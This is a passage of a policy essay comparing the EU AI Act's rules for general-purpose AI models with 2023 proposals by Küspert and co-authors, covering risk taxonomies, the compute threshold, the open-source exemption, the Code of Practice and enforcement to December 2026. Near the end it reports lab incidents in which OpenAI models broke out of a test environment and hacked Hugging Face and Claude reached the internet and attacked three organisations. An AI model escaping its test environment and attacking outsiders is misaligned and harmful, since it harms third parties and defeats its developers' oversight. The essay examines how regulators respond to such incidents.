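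Probabilities would have been hard to defend in 2023, when forecasters had recently been wrong about much simpler questions. Maham and Küspert could still have marked which harms had already occurred, which had appeared only in experiments and which were hypothetical. They could also have asked more often what a model adds to the means people already have of causing harm. They do ask this about malicious software, and say the effect of AI is unclear partly because criminals can already buy such software cheaply. Asking the same about biological weapons would have led them to the comparison that Hong and colleagues later made.

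Such gaps are common in this kind of work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had compared 65 classifications of AI risk by March 2025. On average, these covered 8 of 24 types of risk, and none covered all 24. Twenty-five did not explain their method in any detail. Maham and Küspert's nine risks touch on well over half of the 24 types, which is unusually broad coverage.

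Uuk and colleagues published a more systematic attempt, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, in December 2024. They searched three academic databases, found 1,781 documents and selected 86, with three researchers independently screening the titles and abstracts. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing factors. Their list includes environmental damage, failures of governance and harm to animals, which the July report's map leaves out. The July report was one of eight texts that Uuk and colleagues consulted when choosing their search terms, so the two works are not fully independent.

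They also used "systemic risk" in the AI Act's sense, which depends on the scale of the harm. Loss of control over AI therefore counts as systemic in their taxonomy, while Maham and Küspert treat it as an accident that follows from unreliability. Sorting risks by cause helps a legislator find a remedy. For example, technical research might make a model controllable, but it won't spread the profits more evenly. Sorting by scale makes it easier to see which harms could affect a whole society, whatever their cause.

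Uuk and colleagues searched more carefully, but their review still doesn't show which risks should take priority. They list their categories alphabetically and take no position on how plausible any of them is. They also left out news reports and blogs, where many of the July report's incidents came from. Their review is a better guide to what academics had written by 2024, while the July report better shows what had gone wrong by the summer of 2023.

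## How do the enacted rules compare with what she had argued, and what part did she play?

Public sources give only an outline of Küspert's part in the AI Act. Her Bennett Institute for Public Policy biography mentions her work on the negotiations and at the AI Office but names no provision that she drafted or defended. In the final negotiations on an EU law, the Commission has no vote. Its officials explain the proposal, suggest compromise wording and mediate between the Parliament and the Council. They also present the Commission's line whatever they think of it, so even a full list of the meetings she attended wouldn't show which parts of the law she agreed with.

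Her biographies and the concept note for the 2025 workshop on the AI value chain include nothing she argued as an official. The note, by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the OECD, cites the February article for its distinction between open-source models and models behind an API, so policy researchers were still using the article two years later.

### Three governments against binding rules

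When negotiations began in June 2023, both the Parliament and the Council wanted upstream providers to carry some duties. But at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models, and talks on that part of the law broke down. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. They would have faced penalties only later, if they kept breaking the codes.

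The governments argued, much as Hacker had in the Bundestag, that the risk lies in the applications. They also had Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg to protect. Both companies were trying to compete with OpenAI and had lobbied against heavy obligations on models.

In their July report, Maham and Küspert had already argued that providers would do too little voluntarily because much of the harm falls on other people. That argument applies to this proposal too, since a code without penalties does not change who bears the harm. It is not known whether Küspert raised this with the governments, and her secondment may not have begun by then.

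The compromise of 8–9 December kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for the most advanced models. The Parliament had wanted every provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, but gave this up for most models. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but only as a way to show compliance with a law that carries fines.

### What providers must do

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These duties depend on how advanced the model is and whether the developer makes it freely available.

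| Duty | Ordinary model | Free, open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

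The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from very capable models. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that threshold, while GPT-3 needed about a thirtieth of it. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, for instance because a very large number of businesses use it.

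The threshold is easy to apply, since a provider can work out in advance how much computing power it will use. But it measures computing power rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines settle several questions that the February article left open. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computing power went into it. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and release it under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. A developer who charges for the model, or ties it to a paid service that users can't do without, loses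 the exemption.

Under the guidelines, downstream developers who retrain a model also become providers if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only what they changed.

The Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, turns these duties into concrete steps. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the duties.

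### The CV-screening firm under the Act

The ten-person firm that sells software for scoring job applications still falls into the high-risk category, but its duties haven't started. They were due to start in August 2026, until the AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act a few days beforehand. High-risk duties in employment and similar fields now begin on 2 December 2027, partly because many of the technical standards aren't ready, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The company whose model the firm uses already has duties, whereas under the Commission's 2021 draft only the firm would have had any.

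If the firm uses an API, the provider must tell it what the model can and can't do, how to build it into a product, and what kind of data the model was trained on and where that data came from. The provider must describe its methods for detecting bias in the file for the AI Office, but the Act's minimum list of information for customers doesn't include them, even though a firm whose scores disadvantage applicants with foreign names needs them.

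The firm could point to the Act's broader wording, which requires the information to enable customers to meet their own duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm can also cite an article that requires suppliers of components for high-risk products to agree in writing on information and technical access. If the provider doesn't supply enough, the firm can complain; Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, mentions a reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for downstream companies. But a complaint takes time, and a firm that depends on one supplier may hesitate to make it.

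If the firm instead downloads an open-source model below the threshold, the provider owes it no documentation and only has to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The exemption therefore deprives the firm of information that it can't get from the model's files. This is reasonable for a volunteer developer, who might otherwise not publish at all, but harder to justify for a large company that gives a model away.

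Retraining the downloaded model wouldn't make the firm a provider. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's numerical values) for every token (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the one-third threshold is 4 × 10^22. Retraining the whole model on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/6,700 of that threshold. The one-third rule will affect very few companies of this size.

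### The law beside the 2023 texts

The law most resembles the two texts in putting duties directly on upstream providers, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it. The Council had proposed such duties two months before the February article came out, and the Parliament had adopted its version a month before the July report. Many other people were also asking for such duties.

As Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted, the Act defines a general-purpose AI model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Its open-source exemption departs from their principle of equal requirements for all release strategies, though mostly by waiving paperwork. Above the threshold, open-source models face the same requirements as others, so the problem of misuse after release, which the February article didn't resolve, arises again. In practice, an open-source developer must decide before release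 whether it can safely publish the weights.

The guidelines' test of whether a developer makes money from a model is similar but not identical to the article's distinction between volunteers and companies with a commercial strategy. A large company that publishes a small model free of charge to weaken its competitors gets the same exemption as a student.

The article had also suggested that a temporary code of conduct might be needed while the definition of general-purpose AI was unsettled. The Code of Practice instead covers compliance, while the Act and the guidelines provide the definition. The Code is at least as likely to have come from the three governments' demand for codes as from the article's suggestion.

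Küspert and her co-authors had called for strong technical expertise in government, and the EU has built some. The AI Office employs more than 125 people, but its six units also promote AI research and the use of AI in health care and the public sector (European Commission, *European AI Office*). The team that evaluates models is much smaller, with 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission may appoint outside experts, and a regulation on EUR-Lex governs how it can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. Moës is now vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

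This partly matches the "ecosystem of inspection" described in the February article, although under that idea academics and civil society groups would not have needed an official appointment. The Code also calls for providers of the most advanced models to bring in external evaluators, with some exceptions.

The EU's practice falls furthest short on participation. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of the Code, including downstream companies, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They could comment in meetings or send written remarks within two weeks. Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge of the drafting. The Commission justified these on the grounds that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. That is a fair reason, but the workshops gave the best-resourced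 participants an additional way to press their case. The February article called for policymakers to involve affected people, and a process made up largely of professional organisations, with two-week deadlines, doesn't reach many of them.

### What became of systemic risk

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the top tier must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Maham and Küspert had described close equivalents of all four, but they put the first three under misuse and the last under accidents, rather than under "systemic risks".

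None of the four risks in the Code matches what they did call systemic, such as concentrated economic power. The Act leaves a little room for such concerns, because a model can also fall into the top tier if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for reasons other than its capabilities, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. But the Code then directs the model's provider to the same four risks and leaves it to the provider to identify others.

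The difference has a sensible reason. A provider can test whether its model would help someone build a weapon, and hold the model back if so. It can't test whether the model's commercial success will worsen inequality, and its only remedy would be to sell less. Even so, the EU used the July report's words for a different set of harms and left most of the original ones to other policies, rather than replacing the report's concept with a better one.

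The treatment of discrimination is harder to defend, since bias was the July report's strongest case for acting upstream. Earlier drafts of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Discrimination still comes under fundamental rights, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists among the things the most advanced providers must address. But in the CV firm's case, bias may arise in a model well below the threshold, whose provider doesn't have to assess systemic risks.

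### Complaints from both sides

In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend the Act for two years because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission kept to this for general-purpose AI models, whose rules took effect that August, but that November it proposed the delay for high-risk products that is now law.

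Civil society groups have mostly complained that the rules are too easy to satisfy. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society (where Moës worked in 2023) and two other organisations objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. The threshold is especially vulnerable to this problem because outsiders can only estimate how much computation a provider used for training.

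Two members of the European Parliament have criticised the AI Office's performance. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Uuk also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules while it sought an international agreement on AI, which the United States resists.

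### Enforcement in December 2026

The duties on providers carried no penalties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of finished products built on a model from the same company or group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is one such product. A national authority will supervise the CV firm, which builds on someone else's model.

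The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found its approach very cooperative until then. The requests made clear that the Office now expected the documentation to be ready. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

The first hard case comes from two incidents in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient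 and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. It applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. The Commission can argue otherwise, because in its guidelines it counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout. A provider that lets a model attack outsiders during a test may have assessed that risk badly. Product law usually assumes that a product has a declared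 purpose, and the legislators found a way to regulate one without it. But they kept product law's assumption that danger begins when a product reaches the market.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
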